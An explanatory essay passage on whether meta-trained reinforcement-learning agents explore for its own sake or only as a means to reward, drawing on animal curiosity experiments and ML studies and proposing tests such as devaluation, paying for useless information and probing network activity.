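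The test with swapped controls was harder on RL² because it had trained with only one set of controls, while the new agents learned theirs from scratch. An RL² network that had trained with many sets might have learned to work out a new one in memory. The two kinds of system also overlap. Zheng and colleagues describe their system as a version of RL² in which the part that sets rewards is separate from the part that acts. Pappalardo and colleagues train their source of rewards much as others train RL², except that it outputs rewards instead of actions. An ordinary RL² network could therefore develop both parts, but its training does not guarantee this.

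*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a case with the opposite history. Its outer loop trains one policy to explore and another to earn task reward. The exploring policy gets a bonus for gaining information about which task it is in, plus some task reward. Calculating the bonus requires the task's identity, which is available only during training, so the finished explorer receives no bonus on a new task.

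| Agent | Role of exploring in the outer loop | What the outer loop delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in Empty Rooms | A means to task reward | A reward for exploring |
| Key agent | A means to task reward | A policy that explores |
| MetaCURE's explorer | Mainly rewarded for its own sake | A policy that explores |

The key agent learned to explore for the sake of task reward and MetaCURE's explorer mainly for a bonus, but once in use they are in the same position. If either now explores for its own sake, that is because of how its network works, and its history is at most a clue. Outer loops can also search for new learning rules, as in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026). With an unfamiliar rule, it may be harder to say what counts as a reward for the agent.

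### Is animal curiosity derived from hunger?

For animals, evolution is the outer loop. Psychologists once disputed whether curiosity also has an instrumental origin within an animal's own life. According to Clark Hull's influential theory, all motivation comes from a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. Anything else motivates an animal only because it has occurred together with the satisfaction of those drives. On this theory, a rat likes exploring because exploring has led to food.

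Much of the evidence against Hull concerns animals that explore when they would be expected to eat, or when there is nothing to eat. Nagel describes a 1925 study by Dashiell in which rats returned to their cages after 24 hours without food and found new bedding. They explored the bedding before touching the food, which was in plain view. In a 1931 study by Warden, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed an electrified floor to explore new areas.

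*The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) describes an experiment in which Harlow gave monkeys a puzzle with no food in it. The monkeys improved as quickly as hungry or thirsty animals typically do when they work for a reward. Harlow concluded that monkeys have a basic "manipulatory motive".

The researchers who gave octopuses plastic toys also gave them shellfish of similar size as a control. The octopuses were more likely to handle the shellfish when they were hungry. Hunger didn't make them more likely to handle the toys, so they had probably not mistaken the toys for food.

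These results are evidence against the idea that the animals explored because they were hungry at the time. They are weaker evidence against Hull, who could reply that the animals became interested in exploring because it had led to food in the past, and that this interest now motivated them independently of food, like the craving for the sea in Allport's banker.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne pointed out that animals start exploring too early in life to have learned that it leads to food. Willard Small reported in 1899 that rats were intensely curious at three weeks, but a rat of that age has already fed many times and may have learned the connection. Human infants are better evidence because they begin to explore very soon after birth.

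Singh and colleagues also note that something rewarding only because it predicts food loses its appeal unless food still follows it at least some of the time. A learning agent's stored value for drawers fades by the same process when the drawers are always empty. The opportunity to explore does not lose its appeal this way. Singh and colleagues conclude from the evidence as a whole that evolution built in the motivation to explore.

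If they are right, curiosity is basic for the animal, as hunger is, although both evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Singh and colleagues argue that even sex, like childhood play, only predicts evolutionary success, though the two differ in how directly they predict it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that theories that trace reward to the body's need for balance also rely on evolution, to explain the setpoints. If an evolutionary purpose made curiosity a mere means, it would do the same to every other inborn appetite.

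Evolution may have given animals a policy of exploring rather than a reward for it. Kidd and Hayden consider a monkey that works for a chance to look around. Natural selection may have favoured seeking information in most situations, and they think it would be hard to say whether a monkey with such a policy was truly curious. But there is some evidence of a reward. Singh and colleagues mention that monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and that experimenters can strengthen other behaviour by following it with a chance to explore. Pressing a bar is not an inborn way of exploring, so the monkeys must have learned to do it for the view. An inborn policy of looking around would not explain that learning by itself.

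### Curiosity that follows usefulness

Experiments with toys and puzzles make curiosity look indifferent to use. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue instead that it follows the usefulness of knowledge. They imagine a learner that will be rewarded for responding correctly to things it meets in the future. For each thing, p is the probability of meeting it and c is the learner's confidence that it knows the right response. The value of everything the learner knows is

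V = sum over all things of p × c

Confidence grows with the number of past encounters, h, according to c = 1 − e^(−λh), where λ is how quickly the learner can learn about the thing. A rational learner should explore whatever would increase V fastest. The rate of increase, which Dubey and Griffiths identify approximately with curiosity, is

curiosity = p × λ × (1 − c)

Under this formula, the value of exploring something depends on the environment. If past encounters don't predict future ones, p is unrelated to h, and the most useful things to explore are those the learner knows least about. If things met often in the past are likely to come up again, p rises with h. Completely new things are then unlikely to matter, and the learner has little left to learn about very familiar ones. The table shows curiosity as a percentage of its maximum in each environment, with λ at 0.5.

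| Past encounters | Confidence | Past and future unrelated | Frequent things stay frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 61 | 82 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 37 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 14 | 74 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 2 | 20 |

Psychologists had found evidence that people are most curious about novel things, and also that they are most curious about moderately difficult things, and treated these findings as support for competing theories. Dubey and Griffiths report that people in their experiments followed whichever pattern suited the environment. In their everyday example, someone who lives in San Francisco is normally more curious about the weather there than in Kakamega, a town in Kenya, but this may change if they take a job in Kakamega.

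This account conflicts with the idea that curiosity ignores usefulness, but not necessarily with the idea that it is a final desire. Dubey and Griffiths describe what curiosity is for, take no position on the mechanism behind it, and say they are agnostic about whether the motivation is intrinsic or extrinsic. The reward network in Empty Rooms illustrates how curiosity could depend on usefulness and still be a final desire. It rewarded the learner for finding new places only while finding them was likely to be useful, yet for the learner those rewards were basic.

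The person moving to Kakamega is a harder case because their curiosity changes as soon as they accept the job. Evolution cannot have made that adjustment, so the person must have some sense of what they will need to know. They may want to know about the weather only so they can pack the right clothes. Or the move may have drawn their attention to the weather, and they now also want to know about it for its own sake. The formula fits both descriptions because it predicts which questions will interest people, but not whether they would still want an answer they knew they could never use.

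## Tests that could tell a means from an end

Even if the key agent learned to search because searching led to keys, that doesn't establish why it searches now. If it searches because of what it expects to gain, its searching should change when there is nothing left to gain. Researchers could test this by removing the later trials, making the key worthless, or penalizing the agent for gathering information it cannot use. They could also look inside the network for an estimate of what information is worth.

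### Taking away the future

An agent that explores only as a means should stop exploring on what it knows is the last trial, unless exploring also helps on that trial. If exploring has become an end, the agent should continue, at least while it gives up little reward by doing so. Both results are compatible with the view that neither agent fits the contrast, because training could have produced either policy. The two-arm example suits this test because trying the unknown arm is worthwhile with two pulls left but lowers the expected reward with one.

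Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, came close to running such a test. They proposed that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore if its tasks recur, it remembers earlier trials, and its training credits its actions for rewards they lead to in later trials. They then removed each condition in turn.

Their agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on records of random play to estimate the value of each action from recent observations, actions and rewards. It played three-armed bandits and Frozen Lake, a grid with a goal and several holes, where reaching the goal in t steps earned 1/t. The agent faced the same bandit or grid for a block of trials. After each trial the block ended with probability 1/n, so blocks lasted n trials on average.

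The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for a player that already knows the best choices. In the first table, the agent could remember 1,024 tokens, the small units a language model divides its input into.

| Average trials per block | Bandits | Grids |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

The second table varies the agent's memory, with blocks of 30 trials on average.

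| Memory in tokens | Bandits | Grids |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | Not reported |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurring tasks or enough memory. But they measured exploration mainly by reward, which cannot fully support this conclusion. If each bandit lasts for a single pull, no strategy can beat random play on average, because the agent knows nothing about the arms. Even an agent with a strong preference for untried arms would score about zero. Similarly, an agent that forgets what it finds cannot use it to earn more reward, however much it explores. The scores therefore show that exploring no longer increased reward, but the agent may still have been exploring.

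The researchers also recorded where the agent went in one grid, with long blocks and the full memory. It ranged outward from its starting point in early trials and later kept mostly to routes that led to the goal. In some runs it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, as we would expect if exploring were only a means. In others it never found the goal.

Surprisingly, removing credit for later trials hardly changed the agent's score on bandits, though its score on grids fell from 0.670 to 0.408. So on bandits, the agent seemed to explore even though its training had never rewarded it for the later benefits of exploring.

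Rentschler and Roberts explain this by comparison with Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits. The learner draws a guess about each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest guess. In the two-arm example, the guess for the unknown arm is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so the learner tries that arm 40 percent of the time. A neural network normally estimates an arm's average reward instead, and a learner that compared averages would always choose the known arm, because 0.5 is higher than 0.4. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a transformer's estimates vary with the details of its context, much as if it were drawing guesses. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling.

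If they are right, the agent pulls the unknown arm because, at that moment, it estimates that the arm will give the most reward. It gains information as a by-product, and the arm's novelty adds nothing to its appeal, so this exploration is neither a means to information nor an end in itself. The table shows how this differs from the other two ways of exploring in the two-arm example.

| | Unknown arm, one pull left | Unknown arm, ten pulls left | Untried arm certain to pay 0.4 |
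|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises total task reward | Never tries it | Tries it at once | Never tries it |
| Thompson sampling | Tries it 40 percent of the time | Has a 40 percent chance of trying it on each pull | Never tries it |
| Novelty bonus of 0.2 | Tries it | Tries it at once | Tries it once |

The evidence for pseudo-Thompson sampling is thin. Rentschler and Roberts ran the agent repeatedly on the same bandit, with different random play in its memory each time. Its choices varied at first and then became more predictable. But the differences in memory could have caused the early variation without anything like sampling.

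Ordinary short-sightedness may also explain part of the result. If every payout rate is equally likely at the start, the estimated rate is one half for an untried arm and one third for an arm that has failed on its only pull. A learner that maximizes only the expected payout of the next pull will therefore switch to the untried arm. In the grids, the agent still got credit for later steps within the same trial, so looking for the goal could increase its reward even without credit for later trials.

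The experiment has other limits as a test of motive. Rentschler and Roberts trained a new agent for each condition, so they did not observe how one trained agent responds when future trials are removed. Their blocks also ended at random, so the agent had no signal that a trial was the last. When blocks averaged 30 trials, the agent could expect an average of 29 more after any trial it was on. Before each test, they filled the agent's memory with random play, which may have supplied information it would otherwise have had to find.

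A better test would freeze one agent's weights, tell it how many trials remain, and record what it tries as well as the reward it gets. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent was told how many trials remained, and it scored the same on the first trial whether it had one trial or eight. But exploring in its world often brings reward immediately. Nobody appears to have tested that agent, or Rentschler and Roberts's, on tasks where exploring can bring reward only later.

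Experimenters can also remove the need to explore by supplying the information. *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* describes monkeys choosing between options. Their choices followed the options' initial expected values more closely when they would see the results of both options whatever they chose than when they would not. This suggests that they made some choices in the second case to gain information. For the key agent, a screen by the door could show what is in every drawer. If the agent understood the screen and still opened the drawers, it would not be opening them to find out what was inside.

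### Making the goal worthless

Psychologists have a well-established test of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome, called outcome devaluation. *Predictive representations* (2024) traces it to work by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by feeding the rat until it is full, and lets it press the lever again without delivering any food. Because no food arrives, the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something it does not want. Psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed if it presses less and habitual if it presses as before.

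*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a version of the test that controls for fullness. Before one test, each mouse spent 45 minutes with the flavour of liquid food it had earned by pressing a lever. Before another, it had a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after having the flavour they had earned than after having the other, so fullness alone does not explain the difference.

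Adams found that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training, and later studies replicated this, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. However, in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after two or eight. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had just had alcohol pressed less for it even after at least 100 sessions. The amount of training is therefore an unreliable guide to whether an animal has formed a habit.

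Devaluation shows whether an action still depends on the value of its outcome. If a rat keeps pressing a lever after the outcome has lost its value, the pressing could be a habit or an end in itself. Psychologists do not conclude from this that the rat has come to want lever-pressing for its own sake, but Allport treated similar persistence in rats as evidence that motives can become independent of their origins.

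With its weights frozen, the key agent could learn that keys had become worthless only through its memory. If an engineer set the reward for keys to zero, the agent would behave as before until it picked up a key and saw that it had received nothing. The experimenter could place worthless keys next to the agent, with no drawers in reach, and let it pick up several before returning it to the door of a room full of closed drawers. The agent should now leave the drawers shut if it searches only as a means, and open them if searching is an end or a habit.

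Placing a key in plain view would test whether the agent had registered that keys had lost their value. If it still went to pick up the key, it had not, and we could learn nothing from its searching. An agent that had never met worthless keys in training might well fail this check. But if it had often met them, it would also have learned to stop searching when keys were worthless. One solution would be to train it with other objects that lose their value, such as coins behind doors, and introduce worthless keys only in the test.

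The nearest equivalent for artificial agents is a procedure from *The LoCA Regret* (2020), modelled on experiments with people and rodents. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) used an improved version in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent learns that one place gives a reward of 4 and another a reward of 2. The experimenters then cut the first reward to 1. For a while they start the agent only near that place, in an area it cannot leave without ending the attempt. Afterwards, an agent that uses its knowledge of the routes should head for the second place from almost anywhere outside that area, without further practice.

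PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model of their environment, adapted poorly, as did MuZero in the earlier study. Wan and colleagues also tried three simple planners on a small grid, and only one adapted. The other two mostly moved back and forth and earned no reward. A learner without a model did better than those two because it kept going to the devalued place and collecting a reward of 1.

One of the failed planners had updated its value estimates only for the places it was currently visiting, so its estimates elsewhere still reflected the old reward. Those outdated estimates can explain its failure without assuming that it had come to want anything for its own sake. An agent that keeps searching for worthless keys might also have outdated estimates. The agents in these studies learned by changing their weights, so the results do not show how a meta-trained agent, which adapts through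 its memory, would respond.

Meta-trained networks have done well on a related test. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to detect planning. The agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to state 1 with a probability of 0.8 and to state 2 with a probability of 0.2, and the second does the reverse. One state gives a reward with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.1, and these reward probabilities have a 2.5 percent chance of swapping before each trial.

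Suppose an agent with no idea which state is better takes the first action, lands unexpectedly in state 2 and gets a reward. A learner that just strengthens rewarded actions will tend to repeat the first action. A planner infers that state 2 is 90 percent likely to be the better one. If we ignore the chance of a swap, the first action has a 31 percent chance of reward on the next trial and the second has a 69 percent chance, so the planner switches to the second action.

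Wang and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials and froze its weights. The frozen network behaved like the planner in all eight training runs, although the algorithm that trained it did not plan. So its choice of action seemed to depend on where the action led.

This is not conclusive, because Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that learners without a model can sometimes look like planners on such tasks. Wang and colleagues also examined the influence of choices up to five trials back, which counts against one such alternative. But they had trained their network on the same task with the same transition probabilities, so it could have learned a rule for when to switch. The reward also changed only its location, never its value, so the task cannot show whether an agent would stop exploring if what it was looking for became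 worthless.

Another of their simulations is slightly closer to a devaluation test. A network chose between a safe arm that always paid 1 and a risky arm that sometimes paid 4. One of its inputs was a prediction error, which measured how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. When the researchers lowered this input each time the risky arm paid off, the network chose that arm less, even though its weights were frozen. But it received the altered signal each time after pulling the arm, so it could have learned to avoid the arm directly. Nobody appears to have run a true devaluation test on the exploration of a meta-trained agent.

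### Selling useless information

An agent that explores only as a means should not give up a reward for information it cannot use, but monkeys do. The University of Rochester's *Curious monkeys share our thirst for knowledge* (2015) describes rhesus macaques that gave up a surprisingly large part of a possible prize to learn sooner whether their gamble had won. In 2019, the neuroscientists Maya Zhe Wang and Benjamin Hayden reported that macaques would also give up some juice to see what they would have won by choosing differently.

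*Comparative curiosity* describes a strict definition by which an animal seeks information for its own sake only if it gives up reward for the information, gains no strategic advantage from it, and gives up more reward when there is more to learn. The definition excludes much that people would ordinarily call curiosity. Trying a new food, for example, does not count, because the animal can later use what it learns.

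Even when these conditions hold, there are other explanations. *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* found that macaques learn from seeing what reward a rejected option would have given, and use this in later choices. A monkey may therefore look at such results because they are usually useful, without realising that this time they are not. Signs of reward can also become attractive through association. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, monkeys looked for a cue about a coming reward even when they already knew from an earlier cue what to expect. A monkey that gives something up to learn early that it has won may do so partly because the cue itself has become attractive.

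Capuchin monkeys seem less curious. *For the sake of curiosity* (Haseltine and Beran, 2024) found that people collected information about outcomes they had missed in a computerised gambling task, but capuchins did not. In *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, capuchins readily tested which objects activated a machine when this brought them food, but stopped when it brought no immediate food, even though the result would have helped them on the next trial. An agent can therefore fail to explore because it is short-sighted. Unless it will give up some reward to get useful information, its refusal of useless information is not good evidence that it explores as a means.

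The evidence about people is better, because experimenters can vary how useful the information is. *Counterfactual curiosity* describes a card game in which children aged four and five could use "X-ray glasses" to look at the card they had not chosen. Three quarters of them did so at least some of the time. They looked just as often when they could not replay the round, so they did not seem to look only to do better next time.

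*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) describes experiments in which people risked painful shocks from pens. In the first, 54 students each had ten pens to play with. Students who could tell from coloured stickers which pens gave shocks clicked about three pens, while those who knew only that some pens gave shocks clicked about five.

Cindi May, in Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*, points out that the second group may only have wanted to try one pen of each kind, which takes more clicks when the pens look alike. But if half the pens gave shocks, trying both kinds would take 2.7 clicks on average, compared with two for someone who could tell them apart, so this would not explain five clicks. It also would not explain why people in the study with pens of all three colours clicked mostly yellow ones, when they could have tried both kinds by clicking one red and one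 green.

Later experiments suggest that this curiosity is partly unreflective. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes one in which people could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant insects. Those who had to predict their feelings beforehand clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier. They may have really wanted to know, but wanted more to avoid disgust. Or they may have been resolving uncertainty out of habit, and the habit weakened once they thought about the result.

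The two-armed machine could provide the same test for an artificial agent. After its last pull, the agent could pay to see what the other arm would have given. The answer would not affect any reward, so an agent that explores only as a means should refuse at any price. An agent that wants to know for its own sake should pay more when it is less certain. If p is the probability that the other arm would have paid off, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits, is

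uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table gives an example in which the agent will pay up to 0.10 per bit.

| Chance that the other arm would have paid | Uncertainty in bits | Highest price the agent will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 90 percent | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| 100 percent | 0 | 0 |

An agent that asks out of simple habit would give up the same amount of reward for an answer in all three cases. Training could again confuse the result. If answers had always been useful in training, the agent might give up reward for a useless one by mistake. If it had often met useless answers, each one it requested would have lowered its reward, and training would have tended to remove the interest in answers for their own sake that the test is meant to detect.

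Researchers could train the agent on cases where answers are useless for one reason, such as having no pulls left, and test it on cases where they are useless for another, such as when a sign shows that a different machine comes next. They would need to check separately that the agent understood the sign. They should also test an agent trained with a bonus for seeing answers. If even that agent refused to give up reward for a useless answer, the test would be too insensitive. Nobody appears to have tested in this way whether a meta-trained agent will give up reward for useless information.

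### Looking for the value of information inside the network

A network that explores as a means to reward might represent the expected gain from exploring. In the two-arm example, the value of information is 0 with one pull left and 1.8 with ten, while an estimate of novelty or uncertainty would be the same in both cases. Researchers could look for a quantity in the network that grows with the number of pulls left when there is something to learn and disappears when there is nothing to learn.

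Nobody appears to have found such a quantity in a meta-trained agent, but there is evidence of some things it would depend on. One is how quickly the environment changes, because information soon becomes useless if payouts keep shifting. In a bandit task that alternated between stable and changeable periods, Wang and colleagues found that 37 percent of their network's units tracked the type of period, and that the network learned faster in the changeable ones.

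Trained networks also keep details that an ideal agent would discard, which may make their beliefs harder to identify. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), networks with an added module for predicting what comes next had internal states closer to the ideal agent's. That could make it easier to look for the value of information in those states.

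As with the untrained bandit networks, finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses probes, which are simple programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. In one memory task, a probe could identify a cue the agent had seen earlier with a score of 0.94 to 1.00, even when the network was untrained. The researchers also found that a novelty bonus did not make task-relevant facts easier to read from memory, although they had expected it to.

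Researchers therefore need to change the network's activity and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) does this with "belief patching", which replaces a transformer's representation of its beliefs with one from a different sequence of events. The patched transformer predicted what would follow the other sequence almost as accurately as an unaltered transformer predicts what will follow its own. This is good evidence that the transformer used the beliefs, but its task was prediction, which did not involve exploring.

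In two studies of language models, researchers altered activity related to exploration. One of them, *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), examines how models move between clusters of related items as they search for words. The researchers found a pattern of activity that built up before a model switched to a new cluster. Strengthening the pattern made models switch more often, though the size of the effect varied between models. Weakening it had a less reliable effect. The pattern influences exploration, but it could be a simple tendency to switch rather than an estimate of what switching would lead to.

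*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) studies a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. In the model LLaMA 3.1 70B, the researchers found activity that tracked uncertainty and other activity that tracked empowerment, roughly how many new possibilities an element opens up. Altering the uncertainty activity progressively disrupted the model's play, and altering the empowerment activity generally made it play worse. Because the changes damaged performance, they do not show what the model was exploring for.

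*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose designers prompt a language model to estimate, in bits, how much information each possible action would reveal. Anyone can read the estimate, but the model produces it because the designers asked for it, so we cannot infer from it whether an agent trained on task reward would produce one.

The decisive experiment for the two-armed machine would be to find the network's representation of the number of pulls left and change it from ten to one. If the network then stopped trying the unknown arm, its exploration would depend on how much use it could make of the information. If it kept trying the arm, researchers could next change its representation of what is unknown, so that it represents the arm as already known. If finding things out is an end for the network, it should then explore less, however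 many pulls are left. This experiment would not be possible if training never produced a separate representation of the number of pulls left or of what is unknown.

### Why persistence is not enough

Each behavioural test puts the agent in a situation where exploring is no longer useful. If the agent has rarely met such situations in training and keeps exploring, the cause could be a final desire, a habit or a mistake, as with the agents that hoarded keys in the maze game. Stopping can be ambiguous too, because an agent may have learned to stop at a particular cue, such as a counter showing one trial left.

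We can distinguish a desire to explore from a habit of exploring by testing whether the agent will take other actions in order to explore, as monkeys pressed a bar to see out of a window. For the key agent, we could lock the drawers, make keys worthless, and add a lever that opens a hatch with something different behind it each time. An agent with a final desire to find things out should learn to pull the lever, and should stop if the hatch starts showing the same thing every time. The table gives the results that would distinguish the three possibilities.

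| Test | Explores only as a means | Wants to find things out for its own sake | Has a habit of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys become worthless | Stops searching | Keeps searching | Keeps searching |
| Useless information costs something | Refuses to pay | Pays more when there is more to learn | Pays regardless of how much there is to learn, if at all |
| A screen shows what is in the drawers | Leaves them shut | Leaves them shut | Still opens them |
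| A new lever reveals new things, but keys are worthless | Does not learn to use it | Learns to use it | Does not learn to use it |

The first test cannot distinguish the second column from the third, and the screen cannot distinguish the first from the second. Together, the four tests distinguish all three, but they need two controls. The agent must ignore worthless keys in plain view, to show that it has learned they are worthless. It must also learn to use a new lever when the lever leads to valuable keys, because a frozen network may be unable to learn any new action.

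The agent's behaviour may be mixed. It might keep searching for a while after keys become worthless, give up a little to get information, and learn to use the lever only slowly. It could then have both a weak final desire and a strong habit, and changing its internal activity would be the best way to tell how much each contributes to its behaviour. If it showed the whole pattern in the middle column, people who think the contrast does not apply to artificial agents could still deny that it has desires. Butlin, for instance, would ask whether its goals tend to become coherent. But even these sceptics would have to accept that its exploring no longer depends on keys, and that it does other things in order to explore.

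Nobody appears to have run this combination of tests on an artificial agent. Small networks and the two-armed machine would be a sensible place to start, because researchers can calculate exactly what information is worth and train many copies. They should also run the tests on the novelty agent, since a novelty bonus during training does not guarantee that the finished network seeks novelty for its own sake.
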